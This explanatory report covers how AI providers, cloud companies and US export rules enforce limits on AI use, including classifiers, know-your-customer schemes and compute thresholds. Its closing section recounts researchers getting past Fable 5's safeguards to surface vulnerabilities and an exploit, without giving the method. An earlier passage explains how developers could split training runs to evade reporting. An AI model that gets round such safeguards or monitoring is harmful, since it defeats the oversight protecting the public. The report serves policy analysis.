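# How AI platforms enforce government limits on AI through access controls, technical design and contracts

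## Why governments enforce AI rules through platforms

An AI platform is a company that rents out computing power or offers AI models as a hosted service. Most people and businesses that use advanced AI don't have a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a platform's machines, and the platform can refuse a request, change the response or close the account. This control makes platforms useful to governments that want to limit what people do with AI. A government can try to find and punish each user who breaks a rule, but many of those users are anonymous or live abroad. It can also enforce its rules through the few companies whose machines must process the requests.

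Governments did this in other industries first. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American regulators make large companies police smaller ones. For example, Facebook has to monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers, and Citibank has to audit call centres for deceptive sales practices. This appeals to regulators who are short of staff, because they already supervise the large companies, which then monitor the small ones.

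### The path of a request

A student types a question into a chemistry homework app. The small firm that sells the app is a downstream company, meaning that it builds its product on another company's model. This arrangement is ordinary in the market that Su and Chan (2025) describe in *Assembling platform governance as private ordering in the age of generative AI*, where large providers sell access to models they have already trained and smaller companies use them without building the infrastructure.

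The student's question first reaches the homework firm's app. The firm knows the student's account, and perhaps an email address and a payment card, and it can reject the question before anything leaves its own server. Otherwise, it usually adds standing instructions, such as to answer at school level or stick to chemistry, and sends them with the question through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's machines. The request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the firm's paying account.

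The provider's software checks the key to confirm that the account is in good standing, that it may use this model, and that the request comes from a country the provider serves. If any check fails, the model never runs. On many services, a classifier then reads the text. A classifier is a model that scores requests or answers so that the provider can block or review the risky ones. It gives a question about balancing equations a low score and one about making a nerve agent a high score. The provider can refuse a high-scoring request, pass it to a more restricted model or queue it for an employee to review. If the request passes, the main model answers it unless its training leads it to decline. A classifier may also check the answer and cut it off partway. The provider can log every step.

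The provider may own the chips its models run on or rent them from a cloud company. The cloud company knows who the provider is and how much it spends, but does not normally read the traffic. It can cut the provider off, which would block every user's questions, including the student's.

Tracing the question to a person is harder than blocking it. The provider sees the homework firm's key, but the student's name is in the firm's records. Some providers ask downstream companies to attach a code for each end user, so that the provider can identify one troublesome student's activity among thousands without learning who the student is. Linking the code to a name requires combining records from two companies, or three if a reseller is involved.

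None of these checks applies to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. A student who runs such a model on a laptop needs no key. The downloaded model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but a determined user can remove them with further training.

### Three instruments and three routes

A platform can enforce a rule along this path through access gating, technical design and contracts. Access gating uses technical controls to limit who may use a model or a function, for example by account, identity, location or approved purpose. The key check is a light form of gating. A heavier form is a know-your-customer check, in which the company verifies who a customer is and often who owns it. Technical design means building the product so that it will not do a certain thing, or will do it only in a certain way.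 The provider can train the model to decline, put a classifier in front of it or leave a function out. Under the contracts, the provider's usage policy lists forbidden uses and users, and a flow-down clause requires the homework firm to impose the same rules on its students.

Companies combine access controls, technical design and contracts. A contract that bans customers from a certain country has no effect until someone checks where customers are, and a provider that closes an account wants a contract clause that allows it to do so. Su and Chan class AI companies' policies as "private ordering", meaning rules that private parties make for themselves, largely by contract. They cite Edwards and colleagues, who read the terms of 13 model providers in early 2023 and concluded that the providers pushed responsibility onto users while keeping the profit and the power. Company lawyers write usage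 policies in large part to protect the company, and vague wording often does that better than exact wording, so it would be a mistake to read these policies as statutes.

How does a state's rule get into a company's key check, classifier or contract? Suppose the student does ask for the nerve agent, and the provider's classifier blocks the question. Three different histories could lie behind the same refusal:

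- Delegated enforcement: a law or order requires the platform to enforce a rule against its users. A statute obliges model providers to block recipes for chemical weapons, and the provider complies.
- Requested enforcement: officials ask the platform to act without a binding order, sometimes with the threat of one. Someone from a ministry telephones the provider and asks it to block such questions.
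- Anticipatory enforcement: the platform restricts use on its own initiative to avoid liability or later regulation. The provider's lawyers picture the lawsuit after an attack, and the provider blocks the recipes before anyone asks.

Van Loo similarly divides private enforcement into independent, encouraged and mandated. Mandated enforcement is the same as delegated enforcement. His example of encouraged enforcement is a drug company that the law would hold liable for its ingredient supplier's violations. Nobody orders the company to audit the supplier, but the liability gives it good reason to. Anticipatory enforcement includes that case, as well as companies that police others to keep regulators away, which Van Loo counts as independent. He has no category for enforcement that an official merely requests, though he notes that inspectors often work by informal request. Requests deserve their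 own category because they leave it unclear who made the rule, since the company can blame the ministry and the ministry can reply that the company was free to refuse.

### When the law should hold a gatekeeper liable

The standard theory comes from corporate law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. The typical cases then were accountants and lawyers whose clients committed fraud. A gatekeeper in this sense provides some support that the wrongdoer needs, and the law penalises the gatekeeper for failing to withhold it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions, which in paraphrase are these:

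1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. Gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also noted that gatekeeping burdens innocent third parties, because honest customers find it harder to deal with a gatekeeper that has a duty to be suspicious.

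A hosted model meets the first condition for only some users. The police may never find a fraudster who works from abroad with a stolen card, and even if they did, the fraudster might be unable to pay a judgment. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, make such "judgment-proof" wrongdoers part of their economic case for holding online platforms liable. But the state can directly fine a registered company with an office in the capital, so it is not obvious why it would need a gatekeeper in that case.

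Spier and Van Loo think that online platforms in general don't have enough reason to stop misuse on their own, because platforms make money from engagement and many of the harms fall on people outside the platform's network. They were writing about social media and online shops, but part of their reasoning also applies to companies that host AI models. A provider that charges by the amount of text earns as much from a fraudster's request as from a student's, and the fraudster's victim is not its customer. However, model providers do publish usage policies and run classifiers that no statute requires, because they fear scandal and lawsuits. They have the least reason to stop misuse when the harm is spread thinly over strangers, and the most when a single incident would bring them widespread bad publicity.

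Most of the argument depends on the third condition. While the model stays on the provider's machines, the provider's refusal is final for that model, and few accountants ever had that much control. But Kraakman's wording also covers the wrongdoer's "market alternatives". Van Loo gives the example of an auditor who will not approve a fraudulent sale of securities. Unless the auditor has to disclose the findings, the seller can try another auditor. Similarly, a user whom one provider turns away can try a second provider, a reseller or an open-weight model. So a provider has real power over things that only its own model, or only a few models under similar rules, can do. If a downloadable model can do something about as well, a refusal only briefly delays the wrongdoer. The range of things a provider can prevent therefore shrinks each time somebody releases a better open-weight model.

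How hard it is to detect misuse depends on which job the law gives the gatekeeper. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over time, and whistleblowers, who report to the authorities. A model provider can easily act as a bouncer when the reason for refusal is a user's country or an unpaid bill. Chaperoning used to be expensive, but software has changed that. Spier and Van Loo treat automated monitoring as feasible and count it among the reasons why the old case for immunity fails. A classifier can check every request, but it has no information about circumstances outside the text, so it cannot distinguish a nurse from a poisoner if both ask about the same dose in the same words.

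Some rules are also too uncertain for anyone to apply quickly. Zittrain observed that an online service policing defamation would have to judge whether its users' statements were true. Keller argues more broadly in *Internet Platforms* that lawyers still argue over long-standing doctrines such as copyright and defamation, so nobody can reasonably expect private platforms to do much better than courts and legislatures have.

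Platforms also block innocent requests by mistake. Suppose a provider handles ten million requests a day, and 100 of them are attempts at serious misuse. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent requests. It would then block about 10,000 innocent requests a day, more than a hundred for each attempt at misuse it stops. Blocking that many may be justified to prevent a chemical weapon, but it would be absurd to do so to prevent a rude poem about a minister.

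A badly designed liability rule can also discourage gatekeepers from screening content. In 1991 an American court found the online service CompuServe not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it believed CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, a rival service, as liable as a publisher because it did screen content. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the decision in 1996 with Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

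*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) sets a stricter test than Kraakman did. It argues that the law should add gatekeeper liability only if the combined system would deter wrongdoing at lower cost than punishing individuals and their companies directly, which is difficult, perhaps impossible, to show. Spier and Van Loo are less pessimistic. They accept that liability can discourage useful activity, but they would consider this when choosing between strict and fault-based liability and setting damages, rather than treat it as a reason for immunity.

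Kraakman's accountants had another weakness because their clients paid them. Facebook could replace a critical auditor. Van Loo's newer gatekeepers are in a stronger position because they are usually the customer, or a partner that the smaller firm depends on, and their main sanction is to stop doing business with it. A model provider has features of both. The homework firm pays the provider, as a client pays an auditor, but its app stops working as soon as the provider closes the account. The strength of that threat depends on how quickly the firm could switch to another model.

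### Code as regulation

Kraakman wrote about professionals who decline to give their support. Model providers mostly decline through software, which a separate line of legal theory addresses. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that technical capabilities and design choices, as well as law, impose rules on everyone who takes part in a network, and that policymakers should recognise and use these rules. Lawrence Lessig later made this idea famous. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) named four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. Law and norms work by threatening punishment after the act, whereas code sets a condition of access, such as entering a password.

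In the magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), Lessig argued that the early internet was hard to govern because its basic protocols did not reveal who a user was or what kind of material was passing through. He predicted that new systems for identifying users and rating content would close both gaps, and that together they could allow an extraordinary degree of control. A hosted AI model has both, since the account and its key identify at least the paying customer and a classifier rates the content. States can do to an AI service much of what they struggled to do to the open web, because they can ask one company to change a setting.

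When a platform enforces a rule on a state's behalf, it prevents violations instead of punishing them. A driver rushing to the hospital can break the speed limit and explain why to a judge. If the car cannot exceed the limit, the driver arrives late and there is no offence for a judge to consider. Similarly, when a platform blocks a request, nobody has broken a rule, so no prosecutor has to prove anything and no judge can find that the rule was too broad or that the user had a good excuse. Prevention also applies to everyone at once. Prosecutors enforce a statute one case at a time, and the early cases show everyone else what it covers. When a provider adjusts its classifier, the change reaches every app that uses the model within the hour and affects honest and dishonest users alike.

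For some harms, such as a chemical attack, a state should want this, because punishment afterward cannot bring back the dead. But the same features make mistakes hard to see. Lessig noted that a shopper notices a guard who follows her around a store, whereas a visitor to a website cannot tell who is watching. Similarly, a student who receives an answer with little detail cannot tell whether a filter trimmed it or the model lacked the information. Tien argued that societies often work out norms such as privacy by living with a new technology and debating it, and worried that a government could gradually distort that debate by building its preference into the technology.

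Technical design differs most from ordinary punishment. Access controls can treat each customer separately. Contract enforcement is more like ordinary punishment because the provider closes the account after the customer has done something, though here too the provider can act before any hearing.

Designers can also enforce the same rule with different code. Lessig's example was proof of age. Two systems can both keep children out, but one lets a user prove only that she is an adult, while the other also reveals her name and address. Lessig warned that if the public takes no part in choosing between such designs, programmers and their employers will choose alone.

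### Five questions for any case

Van Loo thought it was too early to reach a firm verdict on companies as public enforcers, but warned that a poorly designed system would create a large area of unaccountable authority. Whether a given arrangement is accountable depends on the answers to five questions about details that refused users rarely see.

1. Who wrote the rule? A legislature may have written all of it, or only a broad aim that the provider's usage policy then turns into working rules. After a telephone call from a ministry, there may be no public text at all.
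2. Who detects violations? It may be the provider's classifier, the homework firm acting under a flow-down clause, or an outsider who complains. Each sees a different part of the path and misses the rest.
3. Who decides? Often an engineer decided months ago by choosing the score above which the classifier blocks, and no person ever considers the particular request.
4. Who bears the cost of error? A wrongful block costs the student an answer and a wrongful ban could cost the homework firm its business, while a missed case falls on the victim. The provider will tend to avoid whichever mistake the law and the newspapers punish.
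5. Who reviews the decision? A court can examine a statute or a formal order. The student who wants to challenge a refusal may have to write to the homework firm, which can write to the provider, which may owe neither of them a reply.

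## Cloud companies checking who rents computing power

Cloud companies do not normally read the questions people send to AI models, but they rent out the computing power that anyone training a large model needs in enormous quantities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use this dependence to enforce AI law. It compares cloud companies to airlines, which check who their passengers are and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which keep records and stop illicit transfers. The proposal covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like, but not those that only offer ready-made models.

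Cloud companies would have four roles. As securers, they protect data centres from attack and customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they store high-level data on who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident. As verifiers, they check details such as a customer's identity or whether a developer reported a training run as required by law. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules, or refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence. A law might separately require them to report to the government.

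The largest AI developers complicate these checks because they often own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Microsoft has such a partnership with OpenAI, as do Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, so that companies cannot avoid them by calling the work internal. This would close the gap in the rules, but a company's report on itself is weaker evidence than its report on an unrelated customer.

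### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies already collect a lot of data to bill customers and keep their machines running. At a minimum, they know who pays and have basic technical data on how the hardware is used. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell, without reading any of a customer's work, whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the work has used.

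A cloud company cannot tell what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless it has access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which special hardware shields the work even from the machine's owner, will one day let customers prove such details without revealing the rest, but this needs more research.

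An earlier paper turned the visible facts into a scheme. When Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made their proposal, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced chips. They borrowed the know-your-customer check from banking and made four recommendations:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total computing operations, that catches developers of the most advanced models and leaves everyone else alone. It revises the figure regularly.
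2. Above the threshold, cloud companies gather information about the customer, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matches a high-risk profile that the government has specified.
3. The Commerce Department hires people who can design and run the scheme with the industry.
4. The United States persuades other countries to adopt compatible rules.

Egan and Heim preferred checking cloud customers to relying on bans on chip sales alone. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot take it back, and the buyer can combine it with other chips. A cloud company can end a rental at any moment and knows how much computing power each customer uses. Egan and Heim also opposed a blanket ban on renting to China because they expected American companies to lose market share while Chinese customers built their own capacity or found it elsewhere, where American officials could not see how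 it was used.

### A reporting threshold, worked through

Suppose the law requires a report on any training run that takes 10^26 operations, and that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The arithmetic is short:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 290 days

The cloud company would see an account using 10,000 chips around the clock for more than nine months, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million. The company would know the customer's name and means of payment, and the steady load would suggest that the customer was training a model, but the company would not know whether the model was for designing proteins or breaking into computers.

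The count is also less exact than it looks, because the bill records hours, which the company has to multiply by an assumed speed. If inefficient software keeps the chips at half that speed, the same bill represents 5 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. Readings from the hardware can reduce this error. Timing is a worse problem, because the total passes 10^26 only at the very end, and after 100 days it is about 3.5 × 10^25. A government that wants a warning before the model exists needs cloud companies to report the computing time a customer has booked as well as the time it has used.

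Suppose the developer instead rents 10,000 chips from each of four cloud companies in turn, for about 72 days each. Each company counts 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold, so none of them files a report. The developer only has to copy the partly trained model from one company's machines to the next, and the second company can't tell from its billing records that the training began elsewhere. Training on all four at once would be harder, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances.

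Egan and Heim anticipated this kind of evasion. They wanted cloud companies to cooperate with each other and with the government, and asked for official guidance on how competitors could share customer information without breaking antitrust law. Alternatively, each company could report usage above a lower threshold, such as 10^25 operations, to a government office that adds up the totals. That office would still need to know who is behind each account. Otherwise, a developer could rent through four shell companies, and the office would not know to add their usage together.

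### American rules from 2009 to 2026

US export law originally did not treat renting out a computer as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology, took this view of cloud computing in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This mattered little until October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips could still lawfully rent them in other countries.

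As a first remedy, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when those customers trained highly capable models. On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry this out. Lu (2025) writes in *Compute Monitoring* that a report would have disclosed the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The proposed rule covered large models with capabilities usable in malicious cyber activity, which under the draft included denial-of-service attacks and the generation of misinformation. The draft did not explain how anyone would determine whether a model had those capabilities.

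The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from President Trump's first term and a later one from President Biden. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, leaving only the older one. Lu still called the rule a draft in the autumn of 2025.

In its last days, the Biden administration also issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the trained parameters of some closed models, which the next section covers. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that month Commerce issued guidance that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*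 (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments had protested the rule, and that the guidance left companies unsure which parts still applied, since some had only codified older BIS positions. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Meanwhile, Congress sought to address the 2009 opinion through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access to controlled technology and punish violations, as it does for exports. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) quotes the House text as letting BIS act where use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December. The think tank IAPS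 objected in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress.

In the same week that the House voted to restrict rentals of computing power, BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some chip sales to China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for those sales.

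### What has been in force since November 2026

The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS decides each application on its merits.

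BIS could act under its existing powers because the rule applies to the chips themselves. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and then starts renting them to a large Chinese company, the operator needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

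"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Commerce calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it has a TPP of roughly 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, which matches the chip in the worked example, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The November threshold is therefore far lower than the one in the example. It also limits how much capacity a data centre may supply at once, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count the total operations a customer uses.

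BIS partly addressed the problem of splitting chips between sites to stay under the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two connected buildings. The definition seems less likely to catch a customer that rents from unconnected companies one after another.

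The rule delegates enforcement to cloud companies. Oddly, BIS (2026) announced the rule but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The public may comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

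Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories are responsible for detection and must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. They must also know something about what the chips are used for, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops. An operator that relies on the exemption must satisfy itself that the chips are being used to rank products and not to train a language model. Cloud and model companies also write ownership tests into their own contracts, which a later section covers.

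A cloud operator risks losing access to American chips if it wrongly serves a customer, but loses only one contract if it wrongly turns one away. A cautious operator will therefore refuse doubtful cases, and the refused customer then depends on someone else being willing to apply for a licence.

The rule is less clear about data centres inside the United States. BIS refers once to overseas data centres and once to data centres "wherever located", but a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would matter most for these domestic data centres, because it would let BIS regulate the rental directly. Wiley reads the November rule as narrowing the 2009 opinion without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements, which should worry operators that relied on the opinion.

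The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so an American company can rent 100,000 chips and train any model it likes without triggering the rule. The rule therefore did not create the general customer check that Egan and Heim proposed.

### Constitutional limits on monitoring

If Congress wanted cloud companies to monitor American customers, it would have to account for the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches but binds only the government and its agents. The police may use what a cloud company finds when it searches a customer's files for its own reasons. But if a law forces the company to search, a court may treat it as a government agent, and the search must then meet constitutional standards.

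Lu draws the line from cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material when they discover it, but not to search for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court relied on that difference when it held that Google had not acted as a government agent in scanning files. Lu concludes that the 2024 draft rule would have been safe on this point, because it required a report only when a cloud company knew that a foreign customer was training a model of the relevant kind. A duty to inspect training data would be less safe. The big cloud companies don't publicly appear to do this now, so they could hardly claim a business reason for starting once Congress required it.

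If companies must report only what they know, those that check the least have the least to report. The draft rule made this weakness worse because its reporting trigger depended on what a model could do, which billing records do not show.

If a cloud company's software flags a training run and no employee examines it, an official's authority to open the underlying data without a warrant could depend on which court hears the case. In cases about abuse images, two federal appeals courts have held that an official who opens flagged data no employee has examined goes beyond the original private search, and two others have held the opposite.

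Customers must also show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, and Lu argues that customers who use these protections have a good claim. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, partly on the grounds that encrypting a text resembles translating it into another language, which historically earned no protection. Courts have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud. The government can obtain usage figures much more easily, because customers have already disclosed them to the cloud company.

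Lu's First Amendment argument concerns the cloud companies' own rights. The government can probably require them to disclose routine figures such as processing power and training time. Its case is weaker if it demands their opinion of whether a customer's model is dangerous. Lu argues that ordering their engineers to write decryption tools would compel speech, because code is a form of expression. This argument is less secure than the one about searches, because a court would have to accept that building such a tool expresses something, and the government would call it ordinary compliance work.

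Supporters of monitoring reply that they never asked for decryption. Heim and colleagues rely on information that cloud companies mostly have already, and Egan and Heim chose total operations as their measure partly because it comes from billing data. Lu's analysis mostly supports such a scheme. But the check that raises the fewest constitutional problems is also the crudest, because a count of operations cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size.

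### Small companies, foreign data centres and cheaper training

Customer checks cost money, and a large cloud company can spread the cost over more customers than a small one. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the duties they propose would fall only on companies able to host very large AI workloads and on customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This reasoning is fair for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but less convincing for the November rule, under which a data centre can reach its threshold with about 760 chips and must trace indirect ownership to find out whether it has.

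Most cloud companies are American, so the United States can at first reach much of the market by regulating at home. Other countries have less reason to like this, since those with few large data centres must live with rules they did not write. Both papers warn that developers will move to more permissive places unless other governments join in, and Heim and colleagues add that American cloud companies could lose foreign customers, including public bodies. They recommend international standards that protect privacy. The November rule relies more on pressure, with BIS threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the required reports are filed. This pressure can work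 while those countries have no good substitute for American chips.

The hardest problem for any fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to reassess the figure periodically. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a model that took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25, or 36 days on the same 10,000 chips. A company renting just under the November limit of about 760 chips could then train it in sixteen months, without its data centre needing a licence.

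The government can lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction subjects more customers to the check. After six years of halving, the same model would need about 160 chips for 290 days and cost a little over two million dollars at the assumed price. Universities and ordinary companies also rent on that scale, so the check would no longer single out the few developers the government wanted to watch.

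## The US government deciding who may use new frontier models

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to look at what finished AI models could do, and for several weeks its officials influenced or decided who could use the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials were worried about the hacking skill of these frontier models, the most capable of their time. In April, Anthropic had shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

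### An executive order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory its testing programme should be had delayed the order for weeks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

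The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, as Heath pointed out in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. News reports often described it as a wait before public release, but the order sets no date for that, so a developer and the government could keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely.

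Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section therefore creates no licensing power, but agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them, which a later clause expressly preserves. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court, so a developer who believed that officials were licensing models anyway could not sue based on the disclaimer.

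Some early critics thought the order did too little. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought it had the right structure but should have been mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or 30 days was too short to find the risks.

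### The letter of June 12

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked hacking requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

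Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company to get a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter.

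Anthropic shut down both models for everyone that night. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An API key identifies a paying company, and an internet address suggests a country, but neither reveals a person's legal status. For export purposes, a French engineer in Boston with permanent residence is not a foreign person, but her French colleague on a temporary visa is. A passport check would not have told them apart, and if they had used Fable through another company's app, Anthropic might not have known about them at all.

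The rule was addressed to one provider, but it gave that provider's customers a reason to check the nationality of their own users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the two models indirectly, for example through a coding tool. It also advised them to trace every internal tool and customer product that might call the models. Some software automatically adopts a provider's latest model, so a firm could have been using Fable without anyone there choosing it.

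### The dispute over the safeguards

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the fullest public account of the government's position, which came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He said the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

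The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another Commerce unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

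The government had a serious argument. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. If one tester could get past those safeguards, officials had reason to fear that the next might find something more serious, even if the first result was modest. According to Sacks, officials had also tried asking first.

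Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the method found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without any bypass. Testers, including some working for the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said that every company's models had narrow bypasses, and argued that recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied across the industry.

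After more testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but its comparison was concrete, and Sacks and Kessler responded with statements about risk rather than a test of their own. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

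The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while the officials seem to have judged it by what it implied about the safeguards. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this method did little harm, but weaker evidence that no other method would reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. If every model on the market has some known bypass, however, the officials' reasoning could apply to all of them, and Lutnick did not explain why he acted only against Anthropic.

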